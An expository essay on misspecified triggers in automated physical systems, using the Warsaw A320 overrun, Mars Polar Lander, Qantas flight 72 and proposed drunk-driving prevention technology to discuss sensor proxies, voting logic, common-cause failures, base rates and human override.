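# Misspecified triggers in automation that acts on physical systems, and the design of human override

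## What a trigger is and how its specification can be wrong

A trigger is a rule, or the output of a learned classifier (a program trained on examples to sort its inputs into categories), that starts a physical action without a new human decision. For example, a car brakes when its radar detects an obstacle, and an implanted defibrillator shocks a heart whose rhythm looks dangerous. Whoever specifies a trigger must decide what to measure, which readings count and what should follow. A misspecified trigger does what its specification says, but the specification does not match what the situation requires, so the trigger can cause harm even when nothing has broken.

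### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 64 passengers and six crew landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One passenger and one of the two pilots died. An A320 slows down on the runway using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing and destroy its lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles onto the wheels. Thrust reversers turn part of the engines' output forwards. Fully deploying either one in the air would be dangerous, so the aircraft's logic kept both locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.

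The exact meaning of "on the ground" appears in the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The ground spoilers, once the crew had selected them, extended if either of two things held: the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on a leg, or the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers had a stricter rule: compression on both legs, with no wheel-speed alternative. The wheel brakes followed separate logic and in their normal mode needed the wheels on both sides to reach 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer worked out. (Elsewhere the Commission puts the figure for the brakes at 72 knots.)

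The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path, and had added speed as a precaution. They came over the runway at almost 159 knots, nearly 30 above the reference speed for their weight, with a tailwind well beyond the permitted 10 knots. They banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right leg touched first. According to the recorder data, reproduced in the University of Bielefeld's (1996) transcription of the accident report, it touched down at 15:33:48, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The nose wheel came down three seconds later. At 15:33:52 the pilots had the reverser levers at full, but the reversers stayed shut. The left leg did not register contact until 15:33:57, nine seconds after the right, when the aircraft had used 1,525 metres of runway.

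The spoilers were then fully up within two seconds, the reversers reached full power three seconds after that, and the wheel brakes began to act about four seconds after the left leg's contact. All three systems worked, but too late for the 1,275 metres of flooded runway that were left, and the aircraft crossed the end at 72 knots.

The delay lasted so long because the wings were still carrying most of the aircraft's weight. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the forces, partly from his own estimates of the aircraft's aerodynamics. At 149 knots the wings carried 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes, leaving about 9 tonnes on the wheels. The trigger required 6.3 tonnes on each of two legs, or 12.6 in total. On his figures, even a perfectly level touchdown would have meant a wait of about four seconds. Wheel speed could also have triggered the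 spoilers, but the tyres were aquaplaning on a film of water and never spun up. The spoilers therefore could not rise until there was enough weight on the wheels, even though raising them would have added that weight.

### The five parts of a trigger

The Warsaw logic, like any other trigger, has five parts: a signal, a condition, an action, a timing and a release. Strictly, only the spoilers had a trigger. The reversers had an interlock, which blocks a human command until a condition holds, but an interlock has the same five parts. Any one of these parts can be wrong even when the other four are right and every component works.

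The signal is the quantity that the machine measures. At Warsaw the signals were shock-absorber compression and wheel rotation. Both are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the condition that matters. *Control*, a chapter of Trevor Kletz's casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a wrong signal at a site whose water supply normally had enough pressure for firefighting. A low-pressure alarm was meant to warn staff when they needed an alternative. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe held its pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The instrument was accurate throughout, but staff needed to know whether water would flow, and pressure in a closed pipe does not show that.

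The condition turns the signal into a yes or a no. It includes the threshold and the logic that joins several signals. At Warsaw, the logic required contact on both main legs, which was too strict. Leyman points out that the larger Airbus A330 and A340 needed only one main leg and the nose wheel. Going by the recorded contacts, flight 2904 would have met that condition about six seconds sooner. A condition can also be too easy to satisfy. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board raised the case of the Airbus A220, whose ground spoilers could deploy automatically during take-off if engine power was too low. Transport Canada, the certifying authority, agreed in November 2020 and required a corrective plan from the manufacturer.

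The action is what the machine does once the trigger fires. At Warsaw the specified action was correct, since the pilots wanted full spoilers and full reverse thrust. The action can be wrong even when the signal and threshold are right. For example, a smoke detector in a tower block could correctly detect smoke and cut the power to the lifts, trapping people between floors in a burning building.

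Timing includes any deliberate wait before the action and the time the machinery takes to act. A factory press might stop only after its guard sensor has detected a hand continuously for half a second, so that electrical noise does not keep halting production. The press will detect every hand, but some hands will reach the danger area before it stops. At Warsaw the delay came from the trigger's condition, but the effect was the same. The aircraft used up 755 metres of runway between the first leg's contact and the second's.

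The release is the condition that ends the triggered state. For example, a cut-out may stop an overheating motor and let it restart once it has cooled. If a jam caused the overheating, the motor restarts with the jam still in place and perhaps with a mechanic's fingers near it. At Warsaw, the reversers stayed locked until both landing gear legs were compressed, and the crew had no other way to release them.

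### Where the borders blur

A component failure occurs when a part departs from its own specification, and repairing the part fixes the problem. Operator error occurs when a person departs from procedure or sound judgment. If a trigger is misspecified, the machine would cause the same harm in the same situation even after every part was replaced with an identical new one. The Warsaw accident meets this test because the Main Commission found that the aircraft was serviceable and its logic ran as designed.

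There is some evidence that this category is large. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of 34 control-system incidents. The study attributed 44% of them primarily to inadequate specification, 20% to changes made after commissioning, and 15% to operation and maintenance. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) carried the analysis over unchanged from the 1995 edition, and the incidents were case studies chosen to teach lessons, so the figures are a poor guide to how often each kind of fault occurs. The percentages also depend on the assumption that each incident has one primary cause.

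The Warsaw accident shows that this assumption is weak. The Main Commission attributed the accident to the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions", and added that design features limiting the use of the brakes had affected what the crew did. The pilots had landed with too much tailwind and too much speed when they could still have climbed away. In his model, Leyman removed one factor at a time. With no delay in the brakes and spoilers, the aircraft stops 2,745 metres from the runway threshold. With the delay left in but the approach speed held to 20 knots above reference, it stops at 2,700 metres. He took the available length as 2,830 metres, so either change alone prevents the overrun in his model. The exact distances deserve only modest trust because some of his inputs are guesses and he disclosed earlier connections with Airbus, but the model reproduces the recorded overrun almost to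 the metre. He concluded that crew, design and airfield were all causes and that it was not useful to pick one.

He also estimated that the braking logic worked at speeds up to 23 knots above a normal approach. When pilots feared windshear, Lufthansa's manual let them add 20 knots, while Airbus's own manual allowed 15. The rule therefore had a margin of eight knots under Airbus's manual but only three under Lufthansa's, in weather where gusts alone could exceed three knots. So whether the rule was misspecified depends partly on the airline's manual.

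EASA's *Airbus A318/A319/A320/A321 Standard Operating Procedures* (2008), a notice from the European aviation regulator, concerns a mistake that pilots of these aircraft make: leaving one throttle lever above idle after touchdown. The ground spoilers then do not deploy, and automatic braking does not start because it depends on spoiler deployment. The regulator listed this as a contributory factor in a number of overruns and rightly described the lever position as incorrect. But the rule that lets one misplaced lever disable two braking aids is a design choice, and the notice dealt with it by changing what pilots do.

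Misspecification is also hard to separate from component failure. Three of the Warsaw aircraft's main tyres had badly worn treads, which made aquaplaning more likely, and aquaplaning kept the wheel-speed signal low. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a sensor failed and the rule acted on its reading alone. Replacing the sensor would have repaired the failed component, but the rule's reliance on a single sensor was a flaw in its specification.

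Human-factors researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) propose classifying automation errors with a scheme built for human performance, which distinguishes skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behavior. They intend it to complement an earlier taxonomy based on visible symptoms. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) doubts that "automation failure" remains a usable concept as the boundary of the system widens. The Warsaw accident supports her doubt, because nothing failed if the system is only the flight computers, but something plainly did if it includes the aircraft, the crew, two manuals and a wet runway.

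### Activations, latches and overrides

A *false activation* occurs when a trigger fires although the condition it is meant to detect is absent, as when spoilers rise during take-off. A *missed activation* occurs when the condition is present but the trigger does not fire. Both terms are defined by the actual condition, not by the trigger's written rule. The A320's logic followed its written rule, but it still missed the actual condition for nine seconds, while the aircraft was rolling down a runway and needed to stop. The number of errors of each kind depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how often the condition occurs among the cases the trigger examines.

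HSE's *Control systems* explains that safety engineers rate a protective system that has to act no more than once a year by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it will not work when called on. If they calculate that figure from the failure rates of parts, it leaves out misspecification, so the water alarm could have had an excellent score.

The *safe state* is the state that designers want a machine to enter when something is wrong. For many machines this is "off". For an aircraft's spoilers it changes at touchdown, when staying locked down goes from safe to dangerous. A *latch* is logic that holds the triggered state until something, often a person, resets it. A latch would have made the overheating motor safer.

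An *override* is a human command that stops, prevents or replaces the machine's action, and *authority* is the amount of physical effect that a controller, human or machine, can have. The Main Commission found that the Warsaw crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers even in an emergency. The crew could have bypassed the wheel-speed condition on the brakes by turning off a switch marked for anti-skid and nose-wheel steering, which put the brakes in an alternate mode. To do so, the pilots would have had to work out within a few seconds why the brakes were not working, and then give up anti-skid protection on a flooded runway.

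With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve before the machine acts. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The second arrangement depends on the person being able to intervene. A crew that selects the spoilers and then monitors their automatic extension looks like a human on the loop, but the Warsaw pilots could not intervene.

### Right for a different world

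Sidney Dekker and David Woods describe the general form of the problem in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, 2024). They call automation literal-minded if it cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Such a system takes actions that are right for its model, but if the real situation is different, those actions are unexpected and may do harm. Dekker and Woods note that warnings of this kind go back more than 70 years, and they think the risk is greater now that people can deploy increasingly autonomous systems.

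The A320's simple model classed an aircraft as on the ground if it had two compressed legs or two sets of fast-turning wheels, and as flying otherwise. Refusing to open the reversers is correct for an aircraft in flight. The actual aircraft was on one leg and a nose wheel, with its wings bearing most of the weight, and the model had no category for that situation. A learned classifier also applies its model literally, but that model consists of patterns drawn from training examples, so there may be no line of code where an engineer could find a condition such as "both legs compressed".

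"Strong" refers to authority. If a low-authority device has the wrong model, it produces a mistaken message, which a person can disregard. If a device can move control surfaces, or keep them locked despite the pilot's commands, the same mistake directly affects the aircraft's speed and the distance it travels. Authority also determines who or what can correct the mistake. At Warsaw the crew could not correct it, and it lasted until drag had slowed the aircraft enough for the second leg to compress.

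When a machine doesn't show which situation its logic has registered, a person learns of the mismatch only from its effects and then loses time diagnosing it. The pilot flying pressed the brake pedals, felt nothing and asked his colleague to help. The right landing gear's contact with the runway had given both men the false impression that the aircraft was firmly down, so pressing harder was a sensible response to the problem they thought they had. People also tend to take silence as reassurance. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* includes in "weak automation bias" the habit of relying on a system's silence without checking readily available evidence that contradicts it.

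The two properties are more dangerous together. An operator can manage a powerful machine that reports its state, because the report gives them something to act on, and a silent machine with little authority leaves time to find out what is wrong. But this danger alone doesn't justify an override on every lock. The A320's lock guarded against a real danger, and a crew able to defeat it on a runway might also defeat it in the air by mistake. Hazard analysis, the methodical search for dangerous situations before a machine enters service, has to weigh the risk of a lock the crew can't override against the risk of one they could override by mistake.

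The Main Commission asked Airbus to study emergency use of the spoilers and reversers regardless of the ground logic. Regulators later required a change to the logic itself. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus was introducing a function to remove part of the wing's lift immediately on touchdown. The Civil Aviation Safety Authority's *Spoiler Phased Lift Dumping* (1997), an Australian directive, dates the manufacturer's first bulletin on "phased lift dumping" to January 1995. France's Direction Generale de l'Aviation Civile's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) required operators of the affected A320s and A321s to activate the function within twelve months. The French directive does not name Warsaw, and its stated purpose was to reduce delays in automatic deceleration after landings in a strong crosswind or on a contaminated runway.

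## What the sensor signal stands for

A trigger acts on a sensor reading, which is only evidence of the condition that matters. The A320's two proxies for being on the ground are good enough on nearly every landing. An engineer who writes a rule in terms of a reading is relying on it to match the condition, even in situations nobody has tried.

A sensor's signal may not match the condition it stands for because of a transient, a brief false reading often caused by a jolt or electrical noise. The usual remedy is to require the reading to last for a minimum time. A sensor can also fail. Software can easily reject an impossible value, but a plausible wrong value is much harder to catch. Even a sensor that works perfectly can respond to something other than the condition. For example, a water detector on a basement floor will respond to water from a mop as well as from a burst pipe.

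Software usually averages, delays or stores sensor readings before a trigger uses them, to keep out the transients and failures just described. But a ten-second average can stay below the threshold during a short, dangerous burst of gas. Storing readings carries the opposite risk, because software can keep using a false reading after the sensor has returned to normal, an error that probably destroyed a spacecraft.

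### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It was supposed to descend on a parachute, release the parachute, and slow itself with rocket engines until its three legs touched the ground. The engines then had to stop within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage on contact with the surface. Software read every sensor 100 times a second and counted two consecutive positive readings from any one leg as touchdown.

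The legs could also produce that signal with no ground beneath them. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory appointed, identified this false signal as the probable cause of the loss. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the movement briefly switched the sensors on. In tests, the false signal typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and the two-reading rule removed only the shortest signals. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. Between those lengths, the result depends on when the readings fall. A 16-millisecond signal, for example, would cover two readings about six times in ten.

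A false touchdown signal at 1,500 metres could still lead to an engine shutdown later, even though the trigger could not stop the engines until radar measured a height of 40 metres. Once a leg had given two positive readings, the software set a stored variable for that leg to "true", and nothing reset it to "false" when the leg settled and the sensor again read "no contact". Nobody had specified this latch. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked the health of each sensor so that it could ignore any that showed contact, since a sensor showing contact at that height had to be faulty. The sensors were now reading correctly and passed, so the stored touchdown would have made the trigger shut the engines down at once. The lander, descending at about 13 metres per second, would have hit the ground at 20 to 22.

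The health check tested the sensor, but the trigger used the stored value. A sensor jammed in the "contact" position would have failed the check and done no harm. The danger was that a sensor that had recovered would pass the check while its earlier "contact" reading remained stored.

A sentence in the project's system requirements could have prevented this. It forbade any use of touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40 metres. According to JPL, the sentence was lost when engineers carried the requirements over into the software specification. The original sentence was meant to guard against transients but did not mention them. The specification did keep a requirement to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, so that the processor's workload stayed constant. This precaution came from trouble on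 earlier missions, and it meant the software was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded.

The code met its specification, although the board called the result a software error. The specification required two consecutive readings from a good sensor but did not require them to be recent. The programmers' tests checked the requirements they had been given, so they could not reveal a missing one.

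Some people on the project had the missing information. A leg test on 16 June 1997 recorded the transient, but the review of the touchdown code two weeks later did not consider it, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but they had no concerns after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described its software design and testing. For the next lander, engineers fixed the fault by adding one line of code that reset the stored value to "false" on every cycle.

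Investigators twice unfolded all three legs of the later lander in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times at least one leg produced a transient long enough to have stopped the engines. The board wrote that there was "little doubt" about the probable cause. But the lost lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody knows whether the false signal occurred or when the engines stopped. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other failures that the board considered plausible, including a loss of control and surface conditions beyond what the lander could withstand. The leg tests make it likely that the trigger would have fired early if the lander was still working when its final descent began, but they can't establish whether it was.

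### Qantas flight 72

Any one of the lander's three sensors could stop its engines. A more cautious design compares several sensors before acting, as on the Airbus A330.

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose dropped sharply without a command from either pilot. The cause was a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the A330's flight control computers were programmed to lower the nose automatically when the angle passed a limit. In normal cruise the angle is about 2 to 3 degrees.

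Three units supplied the angle to the computers, each from its own vane on the fuselage. Two minutes before the first drop, one unit began to send spikes, short bursts of wrong data. The false angles reached 50.6 degrees, and the unit marked them as valid. The other two worked normally. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) concluded in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the faulty unit had probably put one quantity's label on another's value, but it never established what triggered this.

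For most quantities, the computers took the median, the middle of the three values, which a single wild reading cannot move far. Airbus avoided the median for angle of attack because the first vane was on the left side of the fuselage and the second and third were close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, the two right-hand vanes can both differ from the true angle in the same way, even though both are working properly. The median would then come from one of them, even when the left-hand vane was the most accurate of the three. On a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, two vanes on one side were temporarily wrong, and the software rejected the correct one on the other side.

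Airbus then redesigned the algorithm. According to the ATSB, the new version normally averaged the first and second vanes, one from each side, and limited how quickly the result could change. If either vane strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the disagreement lasted more than one second, they rejected air data from that vane's unit for the rest of the flight. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time that the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the computers then had to take a new reading. For that one reading, they did not compare the vanes or limit the change.

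On flight 72, a first spike shorter than one second started the 1.2-second hold, and a second spike was present when the hold ended. The computers averaged the false reading of 50.6 degrees with the correct reading of 2.3 degrees and accepted the result, about 26 degrees. A plain median would have been close to 2.3 degrees.

Two automatic functions responded to the false angle. Stall protection moved the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, by 4 degrees, and a function that counteracts a nose-up tendency at high speed added another 6. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds it had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it returned to its previous altitude. At least 60 passengers had their seat belts unfastened, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling.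 At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

The algorithm was meant to cope with broken components such as the failed unit, and its specification was wrong on this point. Airbus's safety assessment had foreseen a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. It identified only one way a false angle could cause this, which was two units sending wrong data at the same time. Airbus had also considered spikes from a single unit and decided that the algorithm could handle them. In its engineers' experience, very few spikes occurred on any one flight.

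The ATSB knew of no other case of the algorithm failing this way in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and found this rate acceptable under the certification rules for a failure with "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" effects. The design therefore met its numerical target even though the analysis behind it had not covered one way it could fail. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm again.

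### The arithmetic of voting

Comparing sensors is still worthwhile, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can achieve. Suppose each channel (a sensor and the logic that reads it) has a 1% chance of firing when the condition is absent and a 1% chance of not firing when it is present. Suppose also that the channels are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely.

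The following figures assume that channels err independently, each with a 1% chance of a false trigger and a 1% chance of a missed one. In a one-of-two arrangement, either channel can trigger the action, so the probability of a false activation is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. A missed activation requires both channels to miss, which has a probability of 0.01², or 0.01%. Two-of-two logic requires both channels to agree, which swaps the two figures. Two-of-three logic produces an error only if at least two channels do, so false and missed activations each have a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.0298%.

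| Channels that must agree | False activation | Missed activation |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| One of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

With two or more channels, a designer has to choose which error to reduce. Mars Polar Lander used one-of-three logic because a missed touchdown could overturn the lander. This made false touchdowns about three times as likely as with a single leg. The A320's rule that both landing gear legs must compress is two-of-two logic, which protects against spoilers opening in the air but does little to prevent delays like the one at Warsaw. The Boeing 737 MAX's trigger used a single sensor, so it could not check the reading against another.

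Two-of-three logic makes both false and missed activations less likely than a single channel does. Compared with two-of-two logic, it is three times as likely to activate falsely but only about one sixty-seventh as likely to miss a needed activation. These probabilities apply to each case the trigger examines, so the number of false activations in service also depends on the base rate.

Taking the median of three readings is equivalent to a two-of-three vote, because the median exceeds a limit exactly when at least two of the readings do. The A330's computers still checked all three angles, but at the end of each 1.2-second hold they used one value without a vote, so at that moment a single faulty unit could trigger the automation.

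### When the channels share a cause

The improvement in the table depends on the channels' errors being independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's false activations come from a cause that affects all the channels together. That cause then produces a false activation 0.1% of the time under any voting rule. The remaining independent errors add about 0.02% under two-of-three logic, bringing the total to about 0.12%, four times the earlier figure. For two-of-two logic, the total rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Adding channels cannot bring either total below 0.1%, and if all the errors are shared, three channels produce as many false activations as one.

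On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich with 109 passengers. It was raining at departure, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The first angle-of-attack sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute later the second stuck at 4.6. According to The Aviation Herald's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*, the system then disregarded the third sensor because its reading differed from the other two. Investigators had not established in their early findings whether water caused both sensors to stick.

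The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, records that the co-pilot noticed a problem on the airspeed display shortly before 31,000 feet and disengaged the autopilot, and the aircraft began to descend. The protection against a high angle of attack had activated, and normal sidestick movements could not stop the descent. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet before the crew regained control by switching off air data units, which put the flight controls into a mode without that protection. Nobody was hurt. The voting logic had worked as designed when it excluded the only sensor that was still moving.

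An earlier accident shows that sensors can fail together from a cause as ordinary as rinsing the aircraft. In November 2008, an A320 on a check flight crashed into the sea off Perpignan, France. AINonline's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its sensors, and that water entered two of the angle-of-attack sensors and froze at altitude. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the rinsing took place three days before the flight, and both vanes stopped moving shortly after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet. French investigators attributed the crash mainly to the crew's improvised test procedures, so it is better evidence of how two sensors can fail together than of how a failed vote affects an aircraft.

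Airbus had used the suppliers' analyses of how their units could fail to estimate that the chance of two units on an A330 sending wrong angles simultaneously was less than one in a billion per flight hour. The frozen or stuck vanes on the A320 and A321 do not disprove that figure, because those are different aircraft. But an estimate built from the failure rates of separate units can easily leave out a single maintenance job that wets two sensors.

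Software can be a shared cause too. Each of the A330's main flight control computers had two channels, one to issue commands and one to check them. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but from the same specification. This protects against programming slips, which two teams are unlikely to share, but not against a faulty rule that both teams implement correctly. On flight 72, both channels accepted the second spike. They disagreed only because they had sampled the data at slightly different times, and that disagreement caused the first computer to lose control of the elevators. A second computer took over with the same algorithm, and less than three minutes after the first drop, further spikes made it lower the nose again. Three cameras that feed identical copies of one trained classifier would have the same weakness, since an image that misleads one copy is likely to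 mislead the others.

Designers can reduce the overlap by measuring the condition in physically different ways, but one cause may still make both measurements fail. At Warsaw, the aircraft's high speed delayed the compression of the legs and contributed to the tyres aquaplaning.

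## Setting the threshold when real events are rare

A trigger that makes very few errors can still be wrong most of the times it fires, if the condition it detects is rarer than its errors. How often it is wrong when it fires depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of real events on which the trigger fires, and *specificity* is the share of all other cases in which it stays inactive. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real events.

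Suppose a trigger examines N cases and a fraction b of them contain the condition. If its sensitivity is s and its specificity is c, it makes N × b × s correct activations and N × (1 − b) × (1 − c) false ones. Dividing the correct activations by the total removes N:

share of activations that are correct = bs / (bs + (1 − b)(1 − c))

When the condition is rare, 1 − b is almost 1. If the trigger also catches nearly every event, the share of activations that are correct depends on how the base rate, b, compares with the false-activation rate, 1 − c. About half of activations are correct when the two rates are equal, and about one in eleven when the false-activation rate is ten times the base rate.

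### Cars that would refuse to drive

In 2021, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. It must work passively, without requiring the driver to blow into a tube. It can measure alcohol against the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre of blood, infer impairment from how the driver behaves, or do both. The final rule was due in November 2024, but NHTSA had not issued it by February 2026.

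NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, gives accuracy as one reason. It cites a survey estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, the base rate of alcohol-impaired driving is 0.056%, or about one trip in 1,800.

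A detector with 99.9% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would stop about 127 million impaired trips and miss about 127,000. It would also wrongly stop 0.1% of the other 226.9 billion trips, or about 227 million. A driver who makes 1,000 trips a year, always sober, would be wrongly stopped about once a year on average. Only about 36% of the detector's activations would be correct, and perfect sensitivity would leave that share at 36%. To make 90% of activations correct, the detector could wrongly stop at most about one unimpaired trip in 16,000.

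NHTSA's own estimate is much lower. It says that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both false and missed activations, but it does not show a calculation. The figure of 227 million assumes that every car on the road has the detector, that each trip is one test, and that every unimpaired driver faces the same 0.1% risk of a false activation each time. NHTSA may have assumed that only some cars would have the detector. If equipped cars made a tenth of all trips, there would be about 23 million false activations.

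Other published estimates also differ. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, quotes Ann Carlson, then NHTSA's acting head, as saying that Americans make nearly a billion trips a day and that 99.9% accuracy could mean a million false positives. A million a day would be 365 million a year. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that even 99.99% accuracy would wrongly disrupt millions of trips. For 227 billion trips, that accuracy would produce about 23 million false positives, so NHTSA's "tens of millions" fits 99.99% better than 99.9%.

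The weakest assumption, at least for a sensor that measures alcohol, is that all unimpaired drivers face the same risk of a false activation. Suppose the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 grams per decilitre. A driver at 0.07 then has a 16% chance of a reading above 0.08, while a driver who has drunk nothing is eight standard deviations below the limit and has practically no chance of one. Nearly all false activations would affect people who had been drinking but could still legally drive. NHTSA says the error rate of current technology is too high "around the legal limit".

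Other causes can affect people who have drunk no alcohol. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, notes that mouthwash can push a breath reading above the legal limit for up to 15 minutes (IIHS, 2024). Someone who uses it just before driving to work could be refused repeatedly, while most drivers never are.

The base rate is uncertain too. IIHS cites a roadside survey from 2013–14 in which 1.5% of drivers on weekend nights were at or above the limit, and a study in Virginia Beach that found 0.4% among drivers who had not crashed. The same 99.9% detector would be correct in 94% of its activations at the first rate and 80% at the second. If the Virginia Beach rate held for the whole country, Americans would make about 900 million impaired trips a year, seven times the CDC's estimate. The CDC's figure relies on people admitting to driving after drinking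 too much, so it may well be low.

### The supporters' reply

The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) responded to the objection about false activations before NHTSA published these figures. MADD (2025) called the concerns "solvable", suggested phasing in the technology, and warned against "using perfection as an excuse for delay". It also wrote that the technology will not activate if the driver is sober, which would be true only of a detector with perfect specificity.

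A phased introduction could considerably reduce false activations. NHTSA has considered starting with drivers at 0.15 or above, nearly twice the legal limit. A driver at 0.07 would then be eight standard deviations below the threshold in the example above, instead of one. IIHS estimates that preventing all trips at 0.08 or above would save 10,158 lives a year, and that a threshold of 0.15 would save 7,020. The higher threshold keeps 69% of the benefit because the drunkest drivers cause a large share of the deaths. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an earlier request for public comment, reports that nearly two thirds of alcohol-impaired driving deaths involve a driver at 0.15 or above.

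MADD's *Submission to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024) also proposed fitting two systems, an alcohol sensor and a camera that monitors the driver, so that each backs up the other. It did not specify whether either system could stop the car alone or both would have to agree, and the benefit of a second system depends on that choice. If each system is 99.9% accurate and their errors are independent, letting either one stop the car doubles false activations to about 454 million, and only 22% of activations are correct. Requiring both to agree cuts false activations to about 227,000, and more than 99% of activations are correct. If a tenth of each system's false activations shared a cause with the other's, requiring agreement would leave about 23 million false activations, and 85% of activations would be correct.

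These calculations assume an accuracy that nobody has demonstrated. NHTSA knows of no technology whose maker claims an accuracy close to 99.9%. MADD's fact sheet *HALT Drunk Driving Law* says the technology already exists and lists suppliers that have announced it, but gives no error rates. Both can be right, since a detector can be on sale and still be too inaccurate for 227 billion trips.

Such small error rates are also hard to verify, because it takes about 3,000 sober tests without a false activation to be 95% confident that the false-activation rate is below 0.1%. *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment* (Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera system with police officers' ratings, using 36 adults who drove a simulator at five alcohol levels. A study of that size can compare methods, but it is too small to establish such a low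 false-activation rate.

### When a trigger should act

MADD's case against delay depends on how the harm of a false refusal compares with the harm of letting a drunk driver drive. Auto Innovators (2024), the carmakers' association, points out that sober drivers make the vast majority of trips and may not tolerate even occasional false positives. Decision theory can translate a judgment about these two harms into a threshold.

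Let p be the probability that the condition is present, given everything the trigger has measured. Let C_false be the cost of acting when the condition is absent, and C_missed the cost of not acting when it is present, each compared with the right choice in that situation. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Acting is cheaper when

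(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_missed), so the trigger should act when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed activation and a false one do equal harm, the threshold is a 50% probability that the event is real. If a missed activation is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%, and a trigger can be right to fire even when 98 out of 100 such activations are false. A low share of correct activations therefore does not by itself show that a trigger is misspecified.

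Published figures give a rough estimate for the car. Preventing 127 million episodes would save 10,158 lives, or one for every 12,500 episodes. NHTSA values a death at about $14.1 million, so a missed episode costs about $1,130, counting deaths alone. Suppose a false refusal costs a sober driver $50 in taxi fares and lost time. The threshold is then 50 / (50 + 1,130), or about 4%. The 99.9% detector is correct in 36% of its activations, so the car should refuse to drive when it activates, even though most refusals would be false. This argument supports the technology better than the claim that sober drivers will never notice it.

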